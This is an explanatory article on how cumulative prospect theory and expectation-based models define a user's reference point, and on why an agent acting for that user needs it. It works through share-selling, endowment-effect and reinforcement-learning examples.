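# Specifying a user's reference point for an agent that acts on their behalf

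## How a reference point turns outcomes into gains and losses

A reference point is the outcome that a person counts as neither a gain nor a loss. When people evaluate money, time or health, they respond to how far an outcome is from this point as well as to the amount they end up with. A salary of $60,000 is a raise to someone who earned $50,000 last year and a cut to someone who earned $70,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this observation into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. They revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which researchers have since used in machine learning.

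The reference point becomes a practical problem when someone else chooses for the user. A software agent that manages a few investments for a user, and has to decide as the user would want, needs the possible outcomes, their probabilities, and a value for the user's reference point, written r from here on. Plausible candidates for r are the user's current position, an amount the user can be sure of getting, the outcome the user expected, or a goal the user has set. These can differ considerably, and the user may never have mentioned any of them.

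### The value of a prospect

CPT assigns a number to a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, the person forms a picture of the options and their outcomes. In the valuation phase, the person values each prospect and picks the best. The formulas cover only the valuation phase. Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of framing, so somebody has to supply the reference point r as an input to the formulas.

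Given r, a value function v converts each outcome x into a subjective value:

v(x) = (x − r)^α if x is at or above r

v(x) = −λ (r − x)^α if x is below r

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because the exponent α is below 1, each further dollar away from r counts for a little less, which is called diminishing sensitivity. A gain of $10 has a value of 7.59, and a second $10 adds only 6.37. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion. A loss of $10 has a value of −17.07, which is 2.25 times as large as the value of a $10 gain. The value curve is therefore concave above r and convex below it, with a kink at r.

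These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curves to each student separately and reported the medians. Individual answers were noisy. Across students, the cash values for the same gamble in successive sessions correlated at 0.55 on average. The analysis also assumed a value for r, treating an outcome of zero as neutral for everyone. The medians are a reasonable starting point for an unknown user, but they don't show where that user's r lies.

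The last component of CPT is probability weighting. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains, a 1% chance of winning a prize counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. CPT applies such curves to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a particular gain is the weighted probability of doing at least that well minus the weighted probability of doing strictly better. The weight on a loss is the weighted probability of doing at least that badly minus the weighted probability of doing strictly worse.

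Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole value of an uncertain amount X in one line:

CPT(X) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz, with both integrals running from 0 to infinity

Here u⁺(X) is the value of the gain, or zero if X is below r, and u⁻(X) is the size of the loss's disvalue, or zero if X is above r. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses. The reference point therefore determines both the distance that goes into the value function and which weighting curve applies to each outcome.

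### A share at $20

A small investment decision shows how much can depend on r. The set-up comes from *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006), which reports experiments on how investors' reference points move after gains and losses. A user bought a share at $30. It now trades at $20 and will next move to $25 or $15 with equal probability. The agent can hold the share or sell it. Both acts bring in $20 on average, so an agent that maximised expected money would be indifferent.

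The values here leave out probability weighting for now. If the user still measures from the purchase price (r = $30), selling brings a loss of $10, with a value of −17.07. Holding leads to a loss of $5 or $15, and the average of their two values is −16.83, so holding is slightly better. If the user has accepted the fall and measures from the current price (r = $20), selling has a value of 0. Holding brings a gain of $5 or a loss of $5, and because the loss weighs more, the average value is −2.58, so the agent should sell.

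Diminishing sensitivity decides the choice at r = $30, and loss aversion decides it at r = $20. At r = $30 every outcome is a loss, so λ multiplies all the values equally and cannot affect the choice. The user holds because going from a $10 loss to a $15 loss lowers value by less than going from a $10 loss to a $5 loss raises it. At r = $20 the two outcomes of holding are equally far from r, so the curvature cancels and loss aversion alone decides against holding. A user with no loss aversion (λ = 1) would therefore be indifferent at $20 but would still hold at $30.

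Between these two cases the preferred act changes once, at about r = $23.32.

| Reference point r | Value of holding | Value of selling | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −2.58 | 0.00 | Sell |
| $22 | −4.92 | −4.14 | Sell |
| $23 | −6.09 | −5.92 | Sell |
| $24 | −7.28 | −7.62 | Hold |
| $25 | −8.53 | −9.27 | Hold |
| $30 | −16.83 | −17.07 | Hold |

An agent that sets r at $22 when the user's true reference point is $25 will sell a share that the user would rather keep. Near the value of r where the preferred choice switches from selling to keeping, an error of one dollar is enough to produce the wrong choice. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves back in doesn't change the choice at $20 or $30, but it moves the switch to about $22.55, so the exact threshold also depends on parameters that the agent knows only roughly.

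Values in different rows can't be compared, because a user with r = $20 gets higher values than a user with r = $30 whatever the agent does, even though the money is the same. Converting the values back into money shows what a mistake costs. For the user at $30, holding is as good as a sure price of $20.16, so an agent that wrongly sells costs this user the equivalent of 16 cents. For the user at $20, holding is only as good as a sure $18.83, so an agent that wrongly holds costs this user the equivalent of $1.17. Wrongly holding is the much more costly mistake in this example, so an agent unsure of r has some reason to lean toward selling.

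Whether an agent should act on such preferences is open to dispute. Tversky and Kahneman proposed their theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it describes what people choose without claiming that they choose well. An agent that maximises CPT value turns that description into an objective. For the user at $30, it would turn down a certain $20.10 in favour of a gamble worth $20 on average. Someone who regards the user's attachment to the purchase price as a mistake will want the agent to take the $20.10, while someone who thinks the agent should make the user's own choice will want it to hold. Both need to know r, either to follow it or to see how far the advice departs from what the user would have done.

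### Why a fixed reference point adds nothing

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, gives each final outcome a utility and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Reference dependence is compatible with this theory if r never changes and the user does not distort probabilities. We can then define a utility function u(x) equal to v(x) at that r. The CPT value of a prospect is the expected value of u, so the user is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with an unusually shaped utility curve. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) notes this compatibility for a fixed reference point when setting out its general model.

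If a user's r were the same in every decision, the agent could fit a utility curve to their past choices without modeling reference points separately, because the kink in the curve would show up in the data.

The share example shows where that approach fails. A user prefers to hold if ½u(25) + ½u(15) is greater than u(20) and to sell if it is smaller, so no single utility function over prices can produce both preferences. Yet the same person may well hold after buying at $30 and sell after buying at $20, even though the share, its current price and its prospects are the same. Only a change in r accounts for the difference. Expected utility theory can represent two different users by giving each a separate curve, but the agent must then learn each curve from scratch. A common value function with a personal r leaves the agent less to learn, provided it can tie r to something it can find out,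 such as the purchase price.

Tversky and Kahneman's data directly show that such shifts matter. They asked their students to fill in a missing amount so that two even-chance gambles became equally attractive. One gamble offered a loss of $20 or a gain of $50, and the other offered a loss of $50 or a gain of the missing amount. The median answer was $112, so students required $62 of extra gain to offset $30 of extra possible loss, a ratio of about 2.07. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or the missing amount. If only the differences between outcomes mattered, the median answer should also have risen by $70, to $182. It was $149, and the ratio fell to 0.97.

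A second pair of problems, with larger sums and a shift of $150, gave ratios of 2.01 and 1.35. Seventy dollars makes almost no difference to anyone's total wealth, so a smooth utility function over wealth can explain little of a change this large. Moving all the outcomes to one side of zero does explain it, because the kink at r no longer lies between them. The experiment moved the outcomes past a fixed reference point, but an agent has more trouble when the outcomes stay fixed and the user's r moves.

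### The reference point in a reinforcement-learning objective

Many decisions that a user might delegate come in sequences. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such decisions. An agent acts step by step, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The usual objective is the expected total reward. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, the 2015 paper that first combined the two fields, replaced that objective with a CPT value. Its algorithm changes the policy's parameters in random directions, simulates the results, and uses the differences between them to estimate which way to adjust the parameters.

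Lepel and Barakat take the same objective and derive its gradient directly. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps H, and its task is to choose a policy that maximises

CPT(reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at step H)

The agent adds up the outcomes and then compares the total with r, so what happens along the way matters only through the total. Lepel and Barakat contrast their objective with a 2021 method by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, which transforms each period's cost separately and then adds up the results. The two approaches can give different values for the same outcomes. If a user with r = 0 gains $10 on Monday and loses $10 on Tuesday, the two days are neutral when judged on the total, but come to 7.59 − 17.07 = −9.48 when judged day by day with r at zero each morning. A designer therefore has to determine the period over which the user judges gains and losses,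 as well as the value of r.

In Lepel and Barakat's algorithm, the reference point r affects learning through the weight given to each simulated run. A standard policy-gradient method makes the actions in a run more or less likely in proportion to the run's total reward. Their method replaces the total reward with a number that reflects how much that total contributes to the CPT value, which it estimates by sorting the totals from many runs. Without probability weighting, this number is v(total), which is positive if the total is above r and negative if it is below. A total of 20 therefore makes the run's actions more likely if r is 15 and less likely if r is 30.

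The objective also changes what the agent has to remember. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed number of steps, the agent can choose well from the current state and the time alone. Under a CPT objective these may not be enough, because the right amount of risk depends on how far the running total of rewards is from r. Near the end, an agent just above r has a gain to protect, while one far below r may do better to gamble. Lepel and Barakat prove that adding the running total to the state and the time is sufficient when rewards are a deterministic function of states and actions. Their result assumes that r stays constant for the whole run, and planning is harder when r changes during the run.

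Their simulations show the reversal in a simple pair of tasks. In one, the agent chose between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In the other, the same amounts were losses. With r = 0, the CPT agent learned to take the sure gain but to gamble on the losses. An agent trained on expected reward did the opposite in both tasks, because the gamble has a higher average than the sure amount in the first and a lower one in the second. An agent with a conventional risk-averse utility function chose the sure amount in both. Lepel and Barakat also varied r in a test on Bitcoin trading data and found that lower reference points produced higher CPT scores. As with the share, lowering the reference point raises the score by definition, so the higher scores are not evidence of better trading.

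In their healthcare example, a physician uses an agent to help plan treatment for chronic pain, and the patient's pain falls from 7 to 5 on a numerical scale. A patient who regards 5 as normal is back to normal, while one whose baseline is 3 is still in more pain than usual. A method that scores every two-point reduction the same would miss this difference, and could give a wrong estimate of how much risk from opioids each patient would accept for further relief.

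The method does not cover how the agent learns that the baseline is 3 or 5. Lepel and Barakat assume that the utility and weighting functions are known from domain experts, surveys or earlier behavioural studies, and leave the inference of preferences to future work. They remark that practitioners typically learn the reference point from data through personalised tuning, but set it by hand in their own experiments. Models with several decision-makers give each one a separate reference point r, but someone still has to supply its value. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025) lists the reference point among the features that define each participant and allows it to differ between applications. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes a separate reference value in each participant's valuation.

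The lack of a rule for setting the reference point predates prospect theory. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published "The Utility of Wealth", in which, according to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, utility depends on the deviation from customary wealth and not on wealth itself. Customary wealth is the reference point here. Markowitz wanted a formula for it in cases where it differs from present wealth, and admitted, in a passage that Baillon and colleagues quote, "But I do not have such a rule and formula."

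Baillon and colleagues add that a 2013 review by Nicholas Barberis still counted the formation of the reference point among the key challenges in applying prospect theory. They object that a theory with a free r is hard to test. Under the theory, a user who holds the share must have had r above $23.32, and a user who sells must have had it below, so neither choice can count against the theory. An agent has to set r before the choice is made, so it needs a rule that yields a number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in a 1991 paper that the reference point is usually the person's current position, though aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also influence it.

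## The status quo and guaranteed outcomes as reference points

The status quo is the user's position before the decision. Psychological theories of risky choice, including prospect theory, generally use it as the reference point and assume that it is neutral (Mellers and Yin, 2023, *Reference point theory*). Even in a laboratory, researchers have to decide what the status quo includes. Baillon and colleagues' subjects knew they would receive a participation fee whatever they chose, so the researchers set the status quo at the fee and counted only further winnings as gains. A delegated task requires more of these decisions, because the user may have several accounts and the task may run for months.

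### Which position counts

The user in the previous section bought a share at $30. It now trades at $20 and will move to either $25 or $15. Suppose that the user handed the account, which holds only this share, to the agent when the price was $24, and that the user's savings account has earned $6 since then. The table shows the value of both acts, calculated as before, without probability weighting.

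| What the user measures from | r, as a share price | Value of holding | Value of selling | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30 | −16.83 | −17.07 | Hold |
| Account balance at the handover | $24 | −7.28 | −7.62 | Hold |
| Total wealth at the handover | $18 | −0.19 | 1.84 | Sell |
| Account balance or total wealth now | $20 | −2.58 | 0.00 | Sell |
| What happens if the agent does nothing | $25 or $15 | 0.00 | −2.58 | Hold |

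The purchase price is a lagged status quo, a position the user once held and still measures from. If the user measures from the present, total wealth and the account balance are equivalent reference points, since either act changes both by the same amount. Measuring from the handover makes them differ, because the share has lost $4 since then but the savings have gained $6. A user who thinks about total wealth is therefore $2 ahead and breaks even at a share price of $18.

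Doing nothing means keeping the share, so this baseline is $25 if the price rises and $15 if it falls, and holding always matches it. Selling leaves the user $5 below the baseline if the price rises and $5 above it if the price falls. Selling looks worse because the loss weighs more than the equal gain. These are the same values as for r = $20, but with the two acts swapped. An agent that treats its own inaction as neutral will therefore tend not to act, even where a user who measures from the current price would want it to.

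Adding Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves changes none of these choices. An instruction to use the status quo must therefore specify which holdings count and the date from which to measure them.

### The endowment effect

If people measure from what they own, giving something up is a loss and receiving it is a gain. Suppose a mug is worth m dollars to someone who receives it, and ignore diminishing sensitivity. For an owner, losing the mug weighs λ times as much as that gain, so the owner asks for at least λm. Someone who can take either the mug or cash compares two gains and is indifferent at m. A buyer gains the mug but loses money, so the buyer will pay at most m/λ. With m = $4 and λ = 2.25, the three prices are $9, $4 and $1.78. The endowment effect is economists' name for the extra value people put on a thing once they own it.

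Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, measured all three prices. They randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into sellers, buyers and choosers. Each seller received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a list of prices from $0 to $9.25. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price, and choosers marked whether they would rather have a mug or that amount in cash. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same final outcomes, since both would leave with either a mug or some money, yet the sellers' median was 2.28 times the choosers'.

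That ratio is close to the λ of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles. The buyers' median was higher than the $1.39 or so expected if paying for a mug had counted as a loss, so most of them apparently did not see it that way. When the researchers repeated the design with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers. Reluctance to sell was strong in both experiments, while reluctance to buy was weak in the first and moderate in the second. A user may therefore feel the loss of a possession much more than the loss of money meant for spending.

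Ownership does not always have this effect. In another experiment, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, and then traded mugs. The students made as many token trades as standard theory predicts, but only a fifth of the expected mug trades. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expect no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell. They also suggest, however, that owners feel entitled to an earlier price, which would explain why fewer houses sell when prices fall and why shares that have fallen trade less than shares that have risen. If so, an investor who holds shares only to resell them is attached to the old price rather than to the shares, and r lies at the purchase price or a later high.

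### Is it loss aversion?

The main objection is that subjects misunderstand the experiments. They do best by stating their true value under the rules researchers use, but someone used to bargaining may ask high and bid low out of habit. In *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave subjects extensive training before asking for prices, and combined safeguards earlier researchers had used separately. They found no significant gap between selling and buying prices. In a reply under the same title, Plott and Zeiler (2011) concluded that experimenters can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

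Kahneman and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection. In one of their experiments, a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by overstating a value. When the 59 participants traded tokens for hypothetical payoffs, they made nearly all the expected trades, so they seemed to understand the rules. Under the same rules, the median seller of a mug still asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

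Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried and failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's 2005 findings on trained subjects. A reassessment of the 2005 study found no gap for mugs under its procedures but a persistent one for lotteries, both in unpublished data from the original study and in new data. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* tested directly whether confusion about the pricing rules could explain the effect and concluded that it does not. Misunderstanding probably enlarges the gap in some experiments, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap.

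*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* reports four representative surveys of 4,000 US adults, who stated buying and selling prices for lotteries with real money at stake. As usual, selling prices were higher than buying prices. If loss aversion around the status quo caused this gap, people with a larger gap should also be more loss averse when choosing between risky prospects. They were not noticeably so, and selling and buying prices were at best weakly correlated. An agent therefore shouldn't use a user's high asking price to estimate λ, and it has only weak grounds for using the price to locate r.

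### Status quo bias

Loss aversion also predicts that people will keep the option they have when the alternatives are better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose health plan A costs $20 a month less than plan B, but plan B saves $15 a month in charges at the doctor's. If users count the two items separately, a member of plan A who switches loses $20 and gains only $15. A member of plan B who switches gains $20 and loses $15, but with λ = 2.25 that loss weighs as much as a gain of $33.75. Both therefore stay, although both would pick plan A if they were choosing for the first time.

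Knetsch found this kind of reversal with goods in a 1989 experiment, which the mug paper also reports. In a class given mugs, 89% kept them when offered a chocolate bar in exchange, while only 10% of a class given chocolate bars swapped them for mugs. In a third class, which could choose freely, 56% took the mug.

The wider tendency to keep things as they are is called status quo bias. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) demonstrated it in a series of decision experiments and found a substantial bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 US participants, and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

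People also keep the status quo because switching takes effort, or because they expect to regret a change that goes badly. An agent can remove some of these causes. A user who kept an expensive phone contract for years to avoid the paperwork may be happy for an agent to change it, but a user who would see giving up the old contract's features as a loss may not be. Both users have the same record of past choices, so the agent can't tell them apart from that record alone.

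### The security level

People may also measure from an amount they can count on getting. The security level is the largest amount that the user can be sure of from the options on offer. To find it, the agent notes the worst outcome of each option and takes the best of these, which is why Baillon and colleagues call the rule MaxMin:

r = the maximum, over all options, of each option's minimum outcome

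Their example is a choice between two gambles. The wide gamble pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the narrow gamble pays 75 with probability 0.25 and 25 with probability 0.75. The minimum outcomes are 0 and 25, so the security level is the higher of these, 25. Relative to this level, outcomes of 75 and 100 are gains of 50 and 75, 25 is neutral, and 0 is a loss of 25.

If the user's reference point is a status quo of 0, there are no losses. Using Tversky and Kahneman's α and λ without probability weighting, the wide gamble has a value of 28.77 and the narrow one 23.91, so the agent should take the wide gamble. With a reference point of r = 25, the values are 3.22 and 7.82, so the agent should take the narrow one. With probability weighting, the narrow gamble is slightly better even at r = 0 (25.04 against 24.20). If the top prize is raised from 100 to 110, the wide gamble is again better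 at r = 0 and the narrow one at r = 25, even with weighting.

The agent can calculate the security level from the options, without knowing the user's history. In the share example, selling guarantees $20 and holding guarantees $15, so the security level is $20, the same as the current price. But the rule makes r depend on which options are available. If the agent offers a guaranteed payment of 30 alongside the two gambles, the security level rises to 30 and an outcome of 25 becomes a loss, even if the user declines the payment. The rule also ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of receiving nothing lowers an option's minimum to zero.

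### Evidence that people measure from a sure option

The idea behind MaxMin came from a discrepancy between two ways of measuring attitudes to risk. In the certainty-equivalence method, a researcher describes a gamble and looks for the sure amount that a person finds equally good. In the probability-equivalence method, the researcher fixes the sure amount and looks for the winning probability that makes the gamble equally good. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question, using the answer to one question to set an amount or a probability in the next. Standard models of choice imply that the two answers should agree, but the answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments.

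Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is that the fixed sure amount becomes the reference point. An example shows how large the effect could be. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's α and λ and no probability weighting, who measures from zero, values an even chance of winning $100 at a sure $45.50. Asked later what chance of winning $100 is as good as a sure $45.50, this person should answer 50%. But if r has moved to $45.50, winning is a gain of $54.50 and not winning is a loss of $45.50, so the person requires a chance of about 66%.

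Hershey and Schoemaker also considered anchoring, regret and three other behavioural explanations, and found that none alone accounted for the whole pattern. They inferred the movement of r from people's answers.

More direct evidence comes from medical decision research. In *Exploring the reference point in prospect theory*, van Osch, van den Hout and Stiggelbout (2006) asked 45 healthy people to think aloud while answering seven questions. Each question offered a choice between a sure number of years in good health and an even-chance gamble between a longer and a shorter life. A computer adjusted the sure number until the person found the two options equally good. Two coders then marked every remark that used one outcome as the starting point for judging another. For example, if the sure option was 16 years and the gamble gave 40 years or death within a week, a person who spoke of gaining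 24 years or losing 16 was measuring from the sure option.

The sure option was the starting point in 61% of the coded remarks, the gamble's low outcome in 22%, and its high outcome in 17%. No participant used death within a week as the starting point. The percentages are shares of remarks, not people, and they partly reflect the procedure. Van Osch and colleagues acknowledge that the computer drew attention to the sure option's number by repeatedly changing it. About half of the participants were university students, and some participants found it hard to talk while choosing.

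When people did measure from one of the gamble's outcomes, they tended to use the high one in questions about short survival and the low one in questions about long survival. Attention to the changing number cannot explain this pattern, which the researchers attribute to goals. Seventeen participants named a goal with a definite period, such as twenty years to raise children. The length of that period explained 66% of the variance in reference points that the researchers had estimated separately, by fitting an S-shaped curve to each person's choices. Those estimates averaged 14.3 years but varied widely. The researchers also assumed a single r for all seven questions, whereas the spoken remarks suggest that r often followed the sure offer, so the estimates are better evidence that goals influence r than of exactly where r lies.

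The two studies differ on when the sure option matters. Hershey and Schoemaker held that the reference point shifts in questions with a fixed sure amount, while van Osch and colleagues found that people measured from a sure amount that varied. But every screen in the second study showed a definite number of years, so seeing a specific guaranteed outcome may be enough to shift the reference point to it. If so, an agent's own questions can move r.

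Both studies offered an outcome that was certain. MaxMin also applies when no option has a certain outcome. The narrow gamble, for example, guarantees at least 25, but no option pays exactly 25 for certain. The evidence for MaxMin in such choices comes from Baillon and colleagues, who found that it was one of the two most common rules in their experiment.

### Defaults and minimum requirements

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses. It is often the same as the status quo, but not always. Suppose a user pays $40 a month for insurance, and the policy will renew at $55 unless someone cancels it. If the agent finds an equivalent policy for $50, the user is $10 a month worse off than under the status quo but $5 better off than under the default.

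Researchers have sometimes confused status quo bias with the default effect. Yam and Feldman argue that a 2011 study of light bulbs by Dinner and colleagues was presented as a study of defaults but measured status quo bias. In the scenario, one type of bulb was already in the fixtures of a renovated home, so choosing the other type meant replacing it. Yam and Feldman's plan for a new study varies the installed bulb and the default separately. Chambers (2023) assessed this plan in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, before any data existed. One reviewer suggested a cleaner test of defaults, with no bulbs installed and one answer selected in advance.

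Accepting a default reveals little about r. *Choosing to search* points out that a default can create a sense of gain or loss but also affects who looks for something better. Even a user with no reference point will keep the default if searching doesn't seem worthwhile. When an agent makes searching almost effortless, that user no longer has a reason to keep the default.

A minimum requirement is a limit on what the user will accept, and it can be far from r. If the owner of the $20 share needs at least $18 for a bill next week and has no other money available, the agent has to sell whether r is $20 or $30, because holding the share could leave the owner with only $15. If r is $30, the sale meets the requirement but still feels like a $10 loss.

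## Expectations as reference points

People with an expectation-based reference point measure outcomes from what they believed would happen, which the status quo and the security level both leave out. Suppose an employee earns $45,000, expects a raise to $60,000 and gets one to $50,000. This is a gain of $5,000 relative to the status quo, but the employee may well experience it as a loss of $10,000.

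Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, developed a formal theory in which expectations serve as reference points. They argue that it also explains most of the evidence for the status quo as the reference point, because people in those experiments probably expected to keep what they had. A student who has just received a mug expects to keep it, whereas a shopkeeper expects to sell the stock and doesn't count an ordinary sale as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a field experiment by John List in which inexperienced collectors of sports cards showed the endowment effect, while for experienced collectors it was much smaller and statistically insignificant. Expectations can also serve as a reference point when ownership isn't involved. Someone who misses a concert they had expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, even though both have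 the same possessions.

### Consumption utility and gain-loss utility

In the model, an outcome x has a value in itself, called consumption utility m(x), and a second value that depends on how it compares with the reference point r:

u(x | r) = m(x) + μ(m(x) − m(r))

The gain-loss utility function μ has the same general shape as the value function in prospect theory. For moderate sums of money, m(x) is close to x. The examples below leave out diminishing sensitivity, as Kőszegi and Rabin do when isolating loss aversion. A gain of z dollars then adds ηz and a loss of z dollars subtracts ηλz, where η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to consumption utility. The examples use η = 1 and λ = 2.25.

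People are often unsure what will happen, so the model allows r to be a probability distribution, called a stochastic reference point. Suppose someone expected either $0 or $100 with equal probability and receives $50. This is a gain of $50 compared with $0 and a loss of $50 compared with $100, so its value is 50 + ½(50) − ½(2.25 × 50) = 18.75. If the outcome is uncertain too, the model averages the value over every pairing of an outcome with a reference amount. U(F | G) denotes this average for a prospect F when the user expected the distribution G.

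Because consumption utility counts gains and losses equally, it reduces overall loss aversion. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, a dollar lost weighs 3.25/2 = 1.625 times as much as a dollar gained. Tversky and Kahneman's model has no separate consumption term, so an agent would need λ = 3.5 here to reproduce their ratio of 2.25.

### Plans that fulfil themselves

A user's expectations about their own affairs depend partly on what they or their agent will do. Lecture slides from Duke University, *Expectations Based Ref Points* (2024), set out the order of events. The person first makes a plan for every set of options that might arise. The plan and the probability of each set imply a distribution of outcomes, which becomes the reference point. The reference point is already fixed when the person learns which options are available and either follows the plan or departs from it. Any remaining uncertainty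 resolves last.

Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if the person who expects to follow it also wants to follow it when the time comes. When the options are known in advance, this means that U(F | F) is at least as large as U(F′ | F) for every alternative F′.

The $20 share shows how two opposite plans can both pass this test. Suppose that it will now move to $26 or $15 with equal probability. (With the earlier upper price of $25, a user who expected to hold would be exactly indifferent.)

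A user who expects the agent to sell has r = $20. Selling brings neither gain nor loss, so its value is 20. Holding yields $20.50 on average, with an even chance of a $6 gain or a $5 loss, so its value is 20.50 + 3 − 5.625 = 17.88. Since this is less than 20, the user wants the agent to sell.

A user who expects the agent to hold has a reference point of $26 or $15, each with probability one half. Selling for $20 is a loss of $6 relative to the first amount and a gain of $5 relative to the second, so its value is 20 − 6.75 + 2.50 = 15.75. If the agent holds, the price is also $26 or $15, so it matches the reference point with probability one half, exceeds it by $11 with probability one quarter, and falls $11 short with probability one quarter. The value of holding is 20.50 + 2.75 − 6.19 = 17.06, so this user wants the agent to hold.

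| The user expects the agent to | Value of selling | Value of holding | The user prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 20.00 | 17.88 | Selling |
| Hold | 15.75 | 17.06 | Holding |

Both plans are personal equilibria, and they remain so for any upper price between $25 and about $28.13, and also if λ is 3.5. Because the user's expectation is about what the agent will do, the agent can select either equilibrium by announcing that plan. A user who believes the announcement comes to prefer the announced act, and would approve of whichever plan was announced if asked afterwards.

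Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a shopper who knows the price of a pair of shoes. If the shoes are worth $100 to the shopper, then with the same η and λ both buying and not buying are personal equilibria at any price from $61.54 to $162.50. A shopper who expects to own the shoes would feel going without them as a loss, and one who expects to keep the money would feel paying as a loss.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the plan with the highest expected utility among those they know they will carry through. They call this plan the preferred personal equilibrium. The shopper buys if the price is below $100, and the owner of the share sells, because 20 is more than 17.06.

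This ranking compares values across different reference points, which the CPT values of the share did not permit. It makes sense only if the disappointment that comes with holding really makes the user worse off. Holding earns 50 cents more on average, and the user who sells gives that up to avoid the disappointment. Kőszegi and Rabin are more hesitant about the model as a measure of welfare than as a description of behaviour. They think the right measure of welfare lies closer to consumption utility, because people may worry about a single loss that other gains will soon offset, and because people underestimate how quickly their reference point will adjust. Consumption utility on its own favours holding.

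### Committing in advance

A personal equilibrium describes decisions made shortly before the outcome, when it is too late for the choice to change what the person expected. Many decisions are made earlier. Someone who buys a year's insurance, for example, has months to get used to it before any claim. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 sequel, defines a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium for such cases. The reference point adapts to the person's choice, so the best choice is the F with the largest U(F | F).

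For the share at $26 or $15, this again means selling. If the upper price is $30, the user sells under an early binding instruction and holds without one. A user who expects to sell would prefer at the last minute to hold, since holding then has a value of 21.88 against 20 for selling, so they would not carry out the plan to sell. Holding is the only personal equilibrium, and its value is 17.81 once the user has come to expect it. Committing to the sale well ahead would give the user 20. With early commitment, holding is better only if the upper price is above about $41.67.

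Early commitment can also lead people to refuse free money. Suppose someone offers the user a 10% chance of $100 at no cost. The offer is worth $10 on average, but a user who comes to expect it will probably be disappointed. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, its value is 10 − 11.25 = −1.25, so an agent that maximised U(F | F) would turn it down. Kőszegi and Rabin regard this as an extreme form of a real tendency, and mention the idea that a small chance of release can make a prisoner worse off. They also note that people may still accept such offers, because diminishing sensitivity weakens the effect and because people may not foresee how much hope will add to their later disappointment.

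A calculation in the same paper shows how much timing can matter. It assumes diminishing sensitivity and a person with about $1 million who faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. Someone who expected exactly $1 million and is surprised by the gamble would pay about $9 to avoid it. Someone who had anticipated both the gamble and the chance to insure would pay $48, and someone who could commit to insurance in advance would pay $71. A premium that people plan to pay doesn't feel like a loss, but losing the gamble does.

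Other risks reduce these amounts. If the person who would pay $48 also faces an unavoidable gain or loss of up to $100, the figure drops to about $9. With a gain or loss of up to $1,000, it drops to 56 cents. When people already expect to gain or lose, a further small gamble adds little to their exposure to loss. An agent that applies the model therefore has to know which other risks the user has in mind.

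### Disappointment theories

Three theories from the 1980s and early 1990s already based the reference point on what a person could have expected from the option they chose, reduced to a single number. David Bell's 1985 theory uses the option's average payoff. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1986 theory uses its expected utility, leaving out any disappointment, which equals the average payoff when utility is linear in money. Faruk Gul's 1991 theory uses its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person would value equally. If the user holds the share that will move to $26 or $15, the reference point is $20.50 for Bell and for Loomes and Sugden. For Gul, with the earlier weights on gains and losses, it is about $19.19.

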